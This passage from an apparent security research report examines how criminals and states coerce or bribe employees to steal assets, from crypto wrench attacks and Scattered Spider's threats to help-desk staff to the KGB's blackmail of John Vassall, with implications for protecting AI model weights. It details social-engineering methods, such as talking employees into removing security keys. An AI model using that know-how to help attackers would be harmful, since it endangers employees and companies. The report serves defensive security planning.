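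The study then broke each attack into preparation, the attack itself and the aftermath, a method criminologists call crime script analysis. Burglary was the main act in 38 of the 105 news cases, kidnapping in 24 and robbery in 23. Six were murders. Attackers got what they wanted in 70 of the 99 cases with a known outcome, or 71 percent. Experience with computer security did not protect people. The most attacks, 25, came in 2021, when the price of bitcoin reached a record.

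Acquaintances, relatives or business partners were involved in five of the 11 attacks that interviewees described, but in only 11 of the 105 reported in the news. Six of the interview incidents involved blackmail or verbal abuse, compared with three of those in the news. The ten interviewees, recruited partly through a security conference, are not a representative sample. The difference is still plausible, because reporters are more likely to hear about a severed finger than about a former partner threatening to publish intimate photographs. Public lists probably miss most of this quieter coercion, which an employer would also find hardest to notice.

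Victims reported only two of the 11 interview incidents to the police, because they were afraid of drawing attention to their holdings or thought the police would not help. Lopp says in a talk, *Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks*, that the fear of publicity is reasonable, since attackers have struck some people more than once, probably because the first attack put them in the news. CertiK adds that some victims don't report attacks because they would have to explain to the authorities where their money came from. Eleven incidents are too few to estimate the true number of attacks, but the French minister's figures also suggest that public lists miss more than half of them, even before counting those that nobody reports.

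None of these datasets gives an exact count of attacks on company staff. Ordekian and colleagues identified 27 victims, about a quarter, as cryptocurrency professionals or public figures. That group includes people who were only well known for owning coins, and the attackers generally wanted the victim's own money. In only three of the 105 cases did attackers break into a cryptocurrency business and assault its employees. The study excludes insider threats, so it doesn't measure how often criminals force employees to hand over their employer's coins. Most of the evidence for that kind of coercion comes from the bank robberies.

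### Leaked addresses and bribed staff

To attack a cryptocurrency owner, a criminal needs to know who has large holdings and where they live. Exchanges and tax offices hold this information, and some of the people who work for them have sold it.

In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-support agents outside the United States to copy customer records. The records included names, home addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but no passwords or private keys. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep the theft quiet, but it refused. Kraken, another exchange, disclosed a similar extortion attempt in 2026, after insiders in its support operation recorded screens showing client data, according to CertiK.

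Such a leak can lead to physical harm long after the fraud is over. Customers can't move house as easily as they can change a password, and robbers can use balances listed next to addresses to choose which homes to target.

French prosecutors allege that in 2024 a tax official in the Paris area stole files on wealthy cryptocurrency owners, including their addresses and holdings, and sold them to criminal intermediaries. Chainalysis considers leaked data the most likely driver of the French attacks. It notes that the attacks accelerated after January 2026, when the authorities made the tax case public and Waltio, a company that prepares cryptocurrency tax reports, disclosed a breach affecting about 50,000 users.

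The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. The official had allegedly sold the files long before, so news of the sale doesn't explain why attacks rose that month. CertiK says it can't tell from its data how often attackers use information from insiders.

Bribery suits this kind of theft better than threats. A support agent can look up thousands of customers as part of the job, so one payment may buy a great deal of information, and the buyer can stay in another country. A threatened agent may go to the police as soon as it is safe, but an agent who took a bribe would have to admit to a crime. Kidnapping an agent would also bring a large police response, and someone else may be willing to sell the same data.

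Bribery doesn't work on people who own the cryptocurrency they guard, because nobody will sell the key to their savings for less than the savings are worth. The attacker has to use deception or force. An employee guards someone else's property, so a bribe can work, and a criminal has less need for violence. The rise in wrench attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often criminals will threaten an AI company's staff, but it is better evidence of what they will do to a person when they think nothing else will work.

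### What helped victims

Withdrawal delays have stopped thefts in at least two documented cases. Ordekian and colleagues describe two victims whom attackers forced to start transfers from exchanges that held large withdrawals for 24 hours. Both victims reported the transfers in time, and the exchanges stopped them. But a delay only works if the victim is free to raise the alarm before it ends. Balland's kidnappers held him for more than a day, and a gang that knows about a 24-hour delay can plan to wait, as gangs did with time locks on safes.

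Tracing and freezing funds recovered most of the ransom in the Balland case and in a 2026 case in Malaysia. On 17 April, kidnappers in Malaysia seized a South Korean man, held him for four days and demanded 10 million USDT, a stablecoin, from his family. The family paid 3 million. Malaysian authorities froze and recovered 2.46 million of it, or 82 percent, and arrested three suspects.

Other victims had less luck. Attackers in Britain took about $24 million from a cryptocurrency owner who goes by the name Sillytuna, and allegedly moved it across several blockchains before converting it into Monero, which is designed to hide who pays whom. Attackers near Paris forced a couple to hand over roughly €900,000 in bitcoin in March, and nobody had reported recovering any of it when CertiK published its half-year figures in July. Recovery depends on the money passing through a company that can freeze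 it, and on investigators reaching that company before the thief moves the money on. Even a full recovery does not undo the other harm to the victim. If negotiators freeze a ransom too early, the kidnappers may find out while they still have the hostage.

Police freed both Balland and the father in the 2025 case, but only after the kidnappers had mutilated them. By mid-2026 French prosecutors had made about 200 arrests in cases of this kind and were holding 75 suspects before trial. It is less clear whether arrests prevent further attacks. In June 2025 Moroccan authorities arrested a suspected organiser of several French kidnappings, but CertiK sees no decline in attacks afterwards. The organisers recruit young men through messaging apps for a fixed fee and can presumably replace any who are arrested.

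Attacks are succeeding less often. According to Chainalysis, 67 percent of attempts led to a payment in 2024, 49 percent in 2025 and 26 percent in 2026 up to late June. Chainalysis attributes the decline to the attackers rather than to better defences, because attackers in France have become more numerous and less careful in choosing their targets. An attempt without a payment counts as a failure even if the robbers tied up a family for hours because they were wrong about its wealth.

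The most common advice is to split control of the money. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, for example, any two of three keys can approve a transfer, and the owner keeps the keys in different places or gives some of them to other people. CertiK recommends this along with spending limits, delays and a decoy wallet holding a small but believable amount. Ordekian and colleagues also recommend shared keys, because the victim can then truthfully say they cannot transfer the money alone.

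The reasoning for splitting keys is sound but untested, since none of the datasets compares victims who had split their keys with victims who hadn't. Much of the advice also comes from people who sell security, including CertiK and Lopp's company, which offers storage with several keys. That is no reason to distrust Lopp's list, because other people can check its entries against the public reports.

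Splitting keys can fail if all the signers rely on the same compromised software, as they did in the Bybit theft. It also gives little protection if one person controls all the parts, as users of Multichain, a service for moving coins between blockchains, found after Chinese police detained its chief executive in 2023.

A victim who can't pay may also be in more danger than one who can. In October 2025, kidnappers in the United Arab Emirates tortured a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, Roman Novak, and his wife Anna for access to what they believed was $500 million. When the wallets did not hold the expected money, the kidnappers killed the couple. Attackers would be similarly disappointed by a victim who held only part of a split key. A decoy wallet carries a similar risk if the attackers have seen a leaked record of the victim's real balance.

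Split keys and delays would protect people best if attackers knew about them beforehand and stayed away. Private owners can't easily arrange this, because advertising the protection would reveal that they own cryptocurrency. Eight of the ten people whom Ordekian and colleagues interviewed advised keeping a low profile instead. A company is better placed, since people already know that it has something worth stealing. It can publicise that no employee can move the asset alone, and it doesn't have to name those who share control.

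## Threats against IT staff for company passwords

Criminals have also threatened employees by phone and text message to get the passwords to their employers' computer systems. In October 2023, Microsoft described a group that did this, which it calls Octo Tempest. Other researchers track many of the same people as Scattered Spider. The two names don't match exactly because the hackers are a loose, English-speaking network with no fixed membership.

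The group began in early 2022 with SIM swaps, which move a victim's phone number to a SIM card the criminal controls, so that the criminal receives login codes sent by text. The group sold this service to others and used it to steal cryptocurrency from wealthy people. By early 2023 it was stealing data from technology companies and extorting them. In mid-2023 it joined ALPHV/BlackCat, a ransomware operation. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals demand money for the key.

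### How the group obtained logins

The group relied mainly on deception. Its callers researched an employee, imitated their speech, and persuaded the company's help desk to reset the employee's password and second login step. Sometimes they posed as new hires, who often need help logging in and whose voices few colleagues know. The group also sent staff links to fake login pages and bought stolen passwords from other criminals.

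The group made threats far less often. Callers contacted particular employees, mentioned their home addresses and relatives' names, and threatened physical harm unless the employees handed over their company logins. Microsoft published screenshots of some of the messages. In one, the group threatened to "send a shooter to your house" and kill the employee's wife, according to The Stack's *English-speaking ransomware group expanding ops, deploying diverse tools, threats*.

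The same research served both methods, because a home address can help a caller pass an identity check and also make a threat believable.

Microsoft says that the group made such threats "in rare instances", but gives no number. They were probably rare because a threatened employee knows at once that something is wrong and may tell the company as soon as the call ends, while a deceived one may not notice anything for days. The Stack describes threats as the group's fallback when impersonation failed, which is plausible, though Microsoft doesn't say which the group tried first. Microsoft may also have missed some cases, because an employee who gave in and kept quiet would leave much the same login records as one who fell for a fake page.

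### Arrests and later campaigns

Police in several countries have since caught alleged members. In July 2025 British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods, as Krebs reported in *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (2025). Most of the convictions came in 2026:

- In June, Thalha Jubair, 20, and Owen Flowers, 18, pleaded guilty over a 2024 attack on Transport for London, which runs the city's public transport. Krebs (2026), in *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*, adds that a separate US indictment accuses Jubair and others of 120 intrusions that brought in at least $115 million in ransoms. A court sent both men to prison in July, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks*.
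- In September, Ahmed Elbadawy, an early member, pleaded guilty in the United States. Prosecutors want him to forfeit about $17.6 million in cryptocurrency, along with luxury cars and jewellery (Kapko (2026), in *Early Scattered Spider member pleads guilty to cybercrime spree*).
- In November, a US court sentenced Tyler Buchanan, a Scot whom investigators had suspected of leading the group, to six years for his part in stealing more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency (Martin (2026), in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*).

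Buchanan pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and identity theft, and the London pair to conspiring to attack computer systems, so their pleas are little evidence of who threatened employees or how often. The courts were also slow, sentencing Buchanan more than four years after the phishing messages in his case, which dated from the summer of 2022.

The arrests didn't end the threats. By late 2025 a group called Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, which Krebs on Security (2025) describes as probably a merger of Scattered Spider with two other gangs, was extorting dozens of large companies. Krebs on Security's *Please Don't Feed the Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters* (2026) describes how the group pressures employees, executives and their families. The security company Unit 221B advises victims not to pay, because long negotiations encourage the group to do more harm, and says the harassment will end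 in any case. That advice is for companies that have already lost their data, and it doesn't help an employee decide what to do when a caller demands a password.

### Violence for hire

The hackers may be able to carry out their threats even from abroad, because they come from a wider online network called The Com, where members sell violence. In July 2025 the FBI warned about a part of it known as In Real Life Com, which grew out of the SIM-swapping community. Its members advertise shootings, kidnappings, stabbings and assaults, with a price for each. They also sell swatting, which means making a false emergency report to send armed police to someone's home.

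The violent and hacking parts of The Com share members. An FBI overview describes people who start in the violent part, befriend hackers and learn the skills to join them. Europol led a nine-country operation against The Com in 2026, but according to *Online nihilist networks targeted in international crackdown* (Beschizza, 2026), the operation targeted websites hosting violent material, which is a separate problem from threats to company staff.

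The FBI attributes much of the violence to feuds between members, and its warning mentions no case in which a hacker paid for an attack on an employee to get a login. Most such threats may be bluffs, but an employee on the phone can't tell which ones are, and the FBI's warning now gives them a reason to believe the caller.

### What surveys of ransomware victims show

The most widely quoted figures come from Semperis, which sells protection for employee login systems. Semperis asked victims about threats for both its 2025 and 2026 editions of the *Ransomware Risk Report*. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Ransomware Gangs Increasingly Turn to Threats of Physical Violence* (Palmer, 2026) give more detail on the later survey.

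| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,500 IT and security professionals | 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered a successful ransomware attack |
| Countries | Ten | Nine |
| What the figure covers | Physical threats | Psychological or physical threats |
| Share of attacks | 40% | 40% |

Palmer calls the 2026 figure an increase on the previous year, but the number is the same and the category is wider. If physical threats had become more common, the wider category should have produced a higher figure. The 2025 wording also varies between the report, which refers to threats against staff, and the press release from Semperis (2025), which says attackers threatened to harm executives at organisations that refused to pay.

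Accounts also differ on what a 19 percent figure measures. Semperis says 19 percent of victims reported a physical intrusion by attackers. In Palmer's article, the 19 percent refers to threats of intrusion. Information Age's *Ransomware gangs target cybersecurity workers' families* (2026) gives 19 percent as the share of Australian victims who received physical threats. An intrusion is much more serious than a threat of one, so the figure is of little use until Semperis clarifies what it asked.

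According to Pogorelec, attackers threatened employees' relatives or friends at 37 percent of the organisations surveyed. But *Ransomware gangs threaten Australian executives & families* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the equivalent Australian figure as a share of only those attacks that involved threats. If the worldwide figure has the same base, attackers threatened relatives or friends in about 15 percent of all attacks (37 percent of the 40 percent that involved threats).

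The Australian results are the most alarming and the least reliable. Attackers reportedly carried out their threats in 53 percent of cases, and 51 percent of victims hired personal security. If Semperis spread its 1,200 respondents evenly over nine countries, about 133 were in Australia, and about 55 of those reported threats. That would give the 53 percent figure a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. Lagonsin also reports that AI featured in every attack, whereas Semperis puts the worldwide share at 84 percent. Such a unanimous result suggests that respondents were agreeing to very broad questions.

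The surveys are reasonable evidence that ransomware gangs often send frightening messages to staff, but weak evidence of how often anyone faced real physical danger. They don't measure coercion for passwords, because the gangs were already inside their victims' systems and made threats to get a ransom. Semperis found that the share of victims who paid fell from 78 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2026, which may explain why gangs look for other kinds of pressure.

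### Why this resembles an AI company's problem

Threatening an employee by phone takes far less effort than the Belfast bank robbery, which required up to 20 people, two occupied houses and a full day. A caller needs a phone number and some personal details, can try employees at several companies in one afternoon, and risks little if they refuse. The caller also asks for much less, since an employee can give away a password in a minute. Once it had access, Octo Tempest searched its victims' internal documents for network plans, remote-access instructions and stored passwords, so the person it threatened didn't need to know where the valuable data was.

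Octo Tempest's favourite targets, help-desk staff, were also fairly junior. They can't usually open a company's most valuable files, but they may be able to reset the account of someone who can. RAND proposes giving at most 20 people permission to copy model weights, but that limit would not count a support technician who can reset those people's logins. A technician who can do that alone is one of the company's key personnel, even if employed by an outside contractor. Octo Tempest's earliest targets included outsourcing companies of this kind.

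In some ways a phone threat is easier to resist than a tiger kidnapping, because the caller holds no hostage and can't see whether the employee is alerting a colleague. The company can also cancel a stolen login, much as the Northern Bank cancelled its notes, but it has to act before the attackers copy anything important.

### Which defences would have mattered

Microsoft recommends FIDO2 security keys, small devices that prove a user's identity with a secret that never leaves the device. The key works only on the genuine login page, so an employee has nothing useful to read out over the phone, and an attacker can't use a fake page to capture anything that works elsewhere. This should be very effective against a demand for a password alone.

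But Octo Tempest's callers got around security keys by persuading some employees to remove the key from their accounts and others to install software that gave the caller remote control of the computer. A frightened employee could do either as easily as a deceived one. In Microsoft's account of one intrusion, the attackers deceived a help-desk agent, registered their own login method and then changed the login system so that they could sign in as anyone in the organisation. A security key therefore protects an account only as well as the procedure for replacing a lost key does. Microsoft advises companies to let users register new login methods only from trusted locations and approved devices.

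Requiring a second approver for resets would stop a single technician from handing over an account, whether the technician was deceived or threatened. Octo Tempest sometimes got past this kind of check by approving its own requests from a manager's account it had already taken over. The approver should confirm the request in a way that someone using a stolen account can't fake, such as meeting the employee in person. Microsoft also advises companies to bar help-desk staff from resetting the most powerful administrators' accounts, which limits what a threatened technician can hand over.

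Microsoft similarly advises that administrators request powerful permissions for a limited time instead of holding them permanently, and that other administrators be notified when they do. A login extorted while those permissions were inactive would give little access, and an attempt to get more would alert colleagues.

An employee threatened by phone is free to talk once the call ends, so a fast internal line for reporting threats would help. Whoever answers needs the authority to lock the account within minutes, day or night, and to get help to the employee's family. The line also has to run outside the company's usual systems, where the people making the threat might read the report. Octo Tempest joined and recorded victims' calls, sent threats through their internal chat, and used security staff's accounts to switch off protections and delete warning emails.

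Microsoft gives no figures on how often any of these measures stopped Octo Tempest, so the argument for them is based on how the attacks worked. The evidence is weakest for the reporting line, because its value depends on what frightened people do. A useful study would record how soon threatened employees reported the call and what the attackers had done by then.

Some defences could also make threats more common. If a company only trains its staff to recognise impostors, criminals who can no longer fool employees have more reason to threaten them. Limiting what any one employee can give away avoids this problem, because it works equally well against lies and threats.

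## Blackmail in espionage

Most of the threats described so far had to work within hours or days, but a blackmailer can use a damaging secret for years. This suits an intelligence service that wants a steady supply of documents. In 1955 the KGB, the Soviet security service, used compromising photographs to force John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, to hand over secret papers. He was still spying for the KGB seven years later.

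### How the KGB trapped John Vassall

Vassall worked for the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy. In March 1954, aged 29, he went to Moscow as a clerk to the naval attaché. *The Scandalous Case of John Vassall* (Dunton, 2019) tells his story largely from his autobiography and confession. Vassall was lonely at first, and Sigmund Mikhailsky, who worked in the embassy's administrative office and also for Soviet intelligence, helped him get tickets for concerts and plays. The embassy had to hire local staff through a Soviet agency. Davidson-Houston, then Britain's military attaché in Moscow, writes in *Security in Moscow* that diplomats generally assumed all local staff were informers.

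Mikhailsky introduced Vassall to several charming, educated Russians. One of them took him to dinner in a private room at a Moscow hotel, where Vassall drank until he could hardly stand. His hosts had him undress, three men got onto a bed with him, and someone took photographs. No one suggested to Vassall until 1963 that the KGB must have drugged his wine.

Some months later, in March 1955, Vassall went to a flat with a Soviet officer and found KGB men waiting in the next room. They questioned him for hours and showed him the photographs. They threatened to send copies to the embassy, the newspapers and his family, and to put him on trial for sex between men, which was a crime in the Soviet Union. According to The Independent's *Secrets revealed of gay 'honey trap' that made spy of Vassall*, they also threatened to have his diplomatic immunity removed. Vassall refused to sign a confession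 but agreed to come back the next evening.

Vassall could have gone to the ambassador instead, but he later wrote that the ambassador was too cold to understand what had happened, and that he couldn't approach the naval attaché either. Dunton is unconvinced by his complaints about the embassy, because Vassall had no trouble building a busy social life in Moscow. But someone can have plenty of friends without trusting any of them with a secret that could send him to prison. Sex between men was a crime in Britain too, so reporting the blackmail would have exposed him to much of what the blackmailers were threatening.

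The KGB began with small requests. Vassall had to meet its officers every three weeks, and at first they asked only which of his colleagues he liked or disliked. Then they pressed him for papers. He began spying in about September 1955, according to the Lord Chancellor's speech in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1963). Just before Christmas they gave him a cigarette box full of roubles, which he said he was afraid to refuse.

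By then the KGB hardly needed the photographs. They could have cost Vassall his job and perhaps his freedom, but the KGB could also prove that he had passed secrets to the Soviet Union, a far more serious crime. The coercion gradually came to look like a paid job. His handlers sympathised with him about his sexuality and acted like fathers to him. The National Archives' *Spies, social climbers and suspicious stories from the files of MI5* describes a 1971 prison interview in which he still greatly admired one of them.

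### What he passed on and how he was caught

Vassall thought his troubles would end when he left Moscow in 1956, but before he went, the KGB gave him a date and place for their first meeting in London. He worked in the Naval Intelligence Division, then in a junior minister's office, and later in the Admiralty's Military Branch. He took papers out in the evening, had them copied or photographed them himself, and put them back the next morning.

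The papers included details of British torpedoes and anti-submarine devices, according to The Independent. Harold Wilson, the leader of the opposition, told the House of Commons that Vassall had also had access to British and allied atomic material, and that he doubted the government knew everything Vassall had taken (Hansard, 1963).

The KGB paid Vassall £500 to £700 a year on top of his salary of about £700. He rented a flat for £500 a year and took holidays in Capri and Egypt. His colleagues assumed he had private means.

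Defectors eventually gave Vassall away. Information about a spy reached MI5, Britain's domestic security service, in March 1962. Dunton thinks it came from Anatoli Golitsyn, a KGB officer who had defected a few months earlier. A second KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, provided more evidence in June, according to Spartacus Educational's *John Vassall*. MI5 watched Vassall's flat, opened his post and tapped his phone, and police arrested him on 12 September. He immediately told them where to find his cameras and film, and confessed that night.

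A judge sentenced Vassall to 18 years in prison, of which he served ten, and said that one compelling reason for his crimes was "pure, selfish greed". The money may well help to explain why he carried on, but not why he started, because he had already been handing over papers for about three months when the KGB gave him the cigarette box.

### What the official inquiry concluded

A tribunal led by the judge Lord Radcliffe heard 142 witnesses and reported in April 1963. It concluded that no reasonable security arrangements alone could have exposed Vassall as a spy. But it criticised how the Admiralty had selected him for Moscow and found that the embassy had failed to act on a written warning.

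The military attaché wrote that warning on 13 January 1956. It was apparently about Mikhailsky, whose interest in Vassall and several colleagues somebody had reported to the acting Head of Chancery, the diplomat who ran the embassy's office. Davidson-Houston explains that nothing happened because the naval attaché was away, and by the time he came back Davidson-Houston was travelling. The Head of Chancery was on leave, and his deputy didn't want to act on his own authority.

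The tribunal thought that someone should have questioned Vassall directly. He might then have confessed after four months of spying instead of seven years. He confessed readily in 1962, though by then the police had much more evidence against him. Asking a clerk a direct question is a reasonable step, so the possibility of an early confession is hard to reconcile with the tribunal's conclusion that no reasonable arrangements would have caught him.

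Wilson was scathing about the vetting. When the Admiralty checked whether Vassall was fit for top-secret work, it consulted two elderly ladies who knew him socially, but neither of the naval attachés he had worked for in Moscow. One of those attachés had suspected that Vassall was homosexual and had mentioned an "effeminate personality" in a report. Wilson asked how the Admiralty could have missed for six or seven years what the Russians had spotted within months. A note in MI5's files, quoted in *Cocktails and tennis part of notorious British spy's lavish Moscow lifestyle* (Fo, 2022), suggests that the government might have avoided the whole affair by considering those suspicions in 1955.

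Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, told the Commons that the attachés' junior staff would in future come from the armed forces. He also said that embassies would report security worries promptly, which addressed the failure of January 1956. Neither change made it safer for someone in Vassall's position to come forward.

### Targets who told their own side

Mikhailsky tried to trap other people at the embassy. Davidson-Houston describes a young married couple who found they could sell British clothes to Russians for several times what they had paid. The Soviet government had recently made such sales illegal. Mikhailsky acted as their agent, waited until they were well involved, then began to threaten them. They confessed everything to the ambassador and went home before doing any further harm, which Davidson-Houston says is the difference between their case and Vassall's.

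Time's *Sin Along with Sig*, which summarises the tribunal's findings, reports that besides Vassall, Mikhailsky tried to blackmail three Britons over black-market deals and drew at least two people from other Western embassies into homosexual affairs. All of them refused to spy, and their governments sent them home.

Confessing was embarrassing for the couple, but what they admitted could not have put them in prison in Britain. Joseph Alsop, one of the best-known newspaper columnists in the United States, had a secret much more like Vassall's. In early 1957, Soviet agents photographed him with a man in a Moscow hotel room, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reports. According to a declassified CIA memo, they hinted at the Lubyanka, the KGB's headquarters and prison, and at the fact that homosexuality was a crime, but Alsop signed nothing.

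He turned to two friends, the American ambassador in Moscow and the head of the CIA's covert operations. According to The New Republic's *Ben Bradlee*, they persuaded him to write a detailed account of what had happened, in the hope of weakening the threat, since the KGB could no longer threaten to tell American officials what he had already told them. The embassy ordered his tickets, and he left the country after a day's delay.

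Reporting the blackmail kept Alsop from becoming a spy, but it still did him considerable harm. His niece, Winthrop, writes in *My Uncle's "Kompromat"* that his nine-page statement eventually reached J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, and that officials angry about his columns discussed how they might use it. In 1970 the photographs reached journalists in Washington anyway.

Unlike Vassall, Alsop also had powerful friends he could take the problem to, and he didn't depend on a government department for his living. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. But everyone who escaped had someone to tell and a way out of Moscow, and the embassy could have given Vassall both if he had trusted it to. An employer can decide in advance what will happen to staff who admit to a secret, and make sure that junior staff know.

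People who report blackmail can also help their own side. In November 1962, the New Zealand Press Association's *Counter-Espionage By U.K. Embassy Men* relayed a newspaper's claim that British intelligence had fed Moscow false information through several embassy employees who had reported Soviet approaches. If that is true, the KGB had good reason to suspect anyone it had forced to cooperate.

### How many known spies were coerced

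Intelligence officers often explain why people spy with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the idea to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Among known American spies, coercion has been far less common than money or ideology, although the list makes all four motives look equally important.

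The best figures come from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre that keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, covered 173 people from 1947 to 2007. Secrecy News (2008) highlighted its finding on people who spied out of divided loyalties, and noted that 65 percent of American spies were still native-born. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, extended the work to 209 people and gave more attention to leaks, economic espionage and breaches of export controls. It uses the same database, so it isn't independent confirmation of the 2008 study.

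Coders for the 2017 study read public sources and decided what each person's only or main motive was. The table groups people by when they began spying.

| Only or main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 (49%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 (25%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 (13%) |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 (9%) |
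| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 (2%) |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 (2%) |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

"Divided loyalties" means commitment to another country or cause, including ideologies such as communism. "Disgruntlement" covers grievances, usually about work. "Ingratiation" means spying to please someone, such as a lover, a relative or a handler.

Coercion looks a little more common if we include secondary motives, playing some part for 11 of the 209 people (5 percent), compared with 136 (65 percent) for money. (In the latest period, money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people, or 55 percent. The study's summary gives only 28 percent because it counts money as a share of all motives, and many people had several.) *Treason 101*, a US government security briefing that also draws on a database of American spies, likewise says that "recruitment by coercion was rare".

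All five people whose main motive was coercion began spying before 1980. If the period made no difference, the chance of that would be about 0.3 percent, so the decline in coercion is probably real, at least among spies who were found out. Herbig attributes it to the end of the Iron Curtain, after which communist governments could no longer threaten spies' relatives in Eastern Europe, and to growing acceptance of homosexuality, which made exposure less frightening.

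These reasons are plausible for the 1990s but come too late to explain the whole decline. Coercion had already disappeared as a main motive among people who began spying in the 1980s, and the Berlin Wall didn't fall until November 1989. Perhaps Soviet intelligence had less need for blackmail in a decade when so many Americans were willing to spy for money.

### Why coerced spies may be rare

In the latest group, 60 percent of the spies volunteered, often by contacting a foreign embassy. Family or friends recruited 40 percent of the rest, so foreign intelligence services recruited only about 16 people. Even if coercion were the main motive for one in ten such recruits, a group of 16 would include none of them almost a fifth of the time. The zero in the table is therefore weak evidence of how often intelligence services coerce the people they approach.

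A coerced spy is also likely to be a poor one. Someone who resents their handler has a reason to hand over as little as possible, whereas someone who wants money or believes in the cause has a reason to look for more secrets. A coerced spy may also confess once confessing seems less frightening than carrying on. Vassall partly fits this pattern. The tribunal thought a more adventurous spy in his job could easily have got much more secret material. He may simply have been cautious, but the KGB evidently didn't want to rely on fear alone, since it started paying and befriending him within a year.

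Seduction can also work without any threat, and an intelligence service that can get documents through affection has little to gain from blackmail. Herbig mentions an official who believed he was helping his lover with her graduate research, when she was an intelligence agent. Herbig counts such cases as ingratiation, which played some part for 6 people in the first period, 12 in the second and 22 in the third.

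These arguments are much weaker when the thief needs someone's help only once. After a coerced employee hands over a copy of the model weights, the thief needs nothing more from them, and going to the police the next morning won't undo the theft. An intelligence service that finds blackmail too unreliable for a long-term source might still consider it good enough for a single theft.

### What the records leave out

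The PERSEREC figures cover only known American offenders. They exclude Vassall because he was British, Alsop because he refused to cooperate, and anyone who gave in to blackmail but was never caught.

Paid spies escape detection too, so this last gap matters only if coerced spies are harder to catch. They might be, since someone who spies out of fear may have no unexplained money, but they may also be more likely to confess. Vassall's case doesn't settle the question, because he lived well beyond his salary for years and only a defector exposed him.

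The coding of motives probably also hides some coercion. Herbig acknowledges that it was a subjective judgement based on public sources. In the public record of Vassall's case, a judge spoke of greed, newspapers dwelt on Vassall's suits, and an opposition peer told the Lords that Vassall had spied for money. A coder working from that record could reasonably have ranked money above coercion, and so counted one of the best-known blackmail cases of the Cold War as a case of greed.

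The figures also exclude failed attempts. Mikhailsky had at least six known targets, of whom only Vassall is known to have become a spy. A database of spies would include at most one of the six. Blackmail could therefore be common even if it seldom produces a spy, and the tribunal called manufacturing compromising situations one of the Soviet secret service's "regular instruments".

### How the rules gave blackmailers a threat

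The KGB could threaten Vassall with exposure largely because British law and his employer would have punished him for being homosexual. Britain had introduced positive vetting, a system of background checks for sensitive posts, in 1952, but Vassall's job in Moscow didn't require it. In 1956 a conference of senior politicians told departments to look out for "serious failings" such as homosexuality, drunkenness and drug addiction. After the Vassall case the government tightened vetting and extended it to many more posts.

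Parliament decriminalised sex between men in England and Wales in 1967, but officials decided to keep homosexuality as a bar to full security clearance, and it remained one until July 1991. The armed forces kept their own ban until 2000. For those 24 years, a blackmailer could no longer threaten a British official with prison for being gay, but could still threaten his career, because the government's vetting rule made that threat credible.

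The United States had a similar rule. In 1953 President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for treating a federal employee as a security risk, and officials applied the term to homosexuality. In 1995 President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 prohibited discrimination by sexual orientation in granting access to classified information.

These rules could exclude only people who admitted their homosexuality or were found out. They missed those who hid it successfully, who were the ones a blackmailer could use. Supporters of the rules could point out that Vassall would probably never have gone to Moscow if the Admiralty had known that he was homosexual and had enforced its policy, but the policy gave him every reason to hide it.

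It is hard to show that changing the rules reduced blackmail. In the American data, coercion had disappeared as a main motive more than a decade before Clinton's order. Herbig doesn't say how many of the five coerced spies faced threats over their sexuality and how many over their relatives, and five cases would be too few to measure the effect. The change did remove one threat, since a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening to tell an employer something it already knows and accepts. Someone who hasn't told their family may still be vulnerable.

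The harm done by the official fear is easier to document. The MI5 files on Vassall contain repeated inquiries into whether his acquaintances were homosexual. Lexden, reviewing a book about the case, writes that several civil servants, diplomats and military officers had their careers damaged or ruined because they had slept with Vassall, though none of them had compromised Britain's security.

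## Arrest, detention and threats to relatives by states

A government that uses its own police on its own territory can coerce an employee openly and often lawfully, whereas the KGB could use its photographs of Vassall only while his employer didn't know about them. The police can arrest the employee, take their phone and laptop, refuse to let them leave the country and bring in their parents for questioning. Unlike a kidnapper's victim, the employee can't hope for rescue by the police.

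A state also has more time than the Belfast gang, which had to finish within a day, because police can hold a suspect for months. Time locks and withdrawal delays therefore do little against a government unless other people use the delay to put the asset out of its reach.

A state can take some of what it wants without anyone's cooperation. RAND says that states often get into travellers' devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection, and that even locked and encrypted devices may be vulnerable. It cites the laptop of Carlos Gutierrez, a former US commerce secretary, which is believed to have been copied during an official trip to China in 2007. Democracies search devices too. American border officers detained an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on his way home from Chile and pressed him to let them search his NASA-issued phone.

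Governments can also write the threat into law. Courts in democracies, too, order companies to hand over data and can punish people who refuse. The important difference between countries, for the employee, is whether they can challenge the order before an independent judge without risking arrest.

### The voting app in Moscow

In 2021 allies of the jailed Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny ran a project called Smart Voting, which told opponents of the ruling party which candidates to support. Apple and Google both offered its app. On 19 August the Russian censor, Roskomnadzor, ordered them to disable it in Russia, according to Meduza (2021), an independent Russian news site. Both companies kept the app available there for another four weeks.

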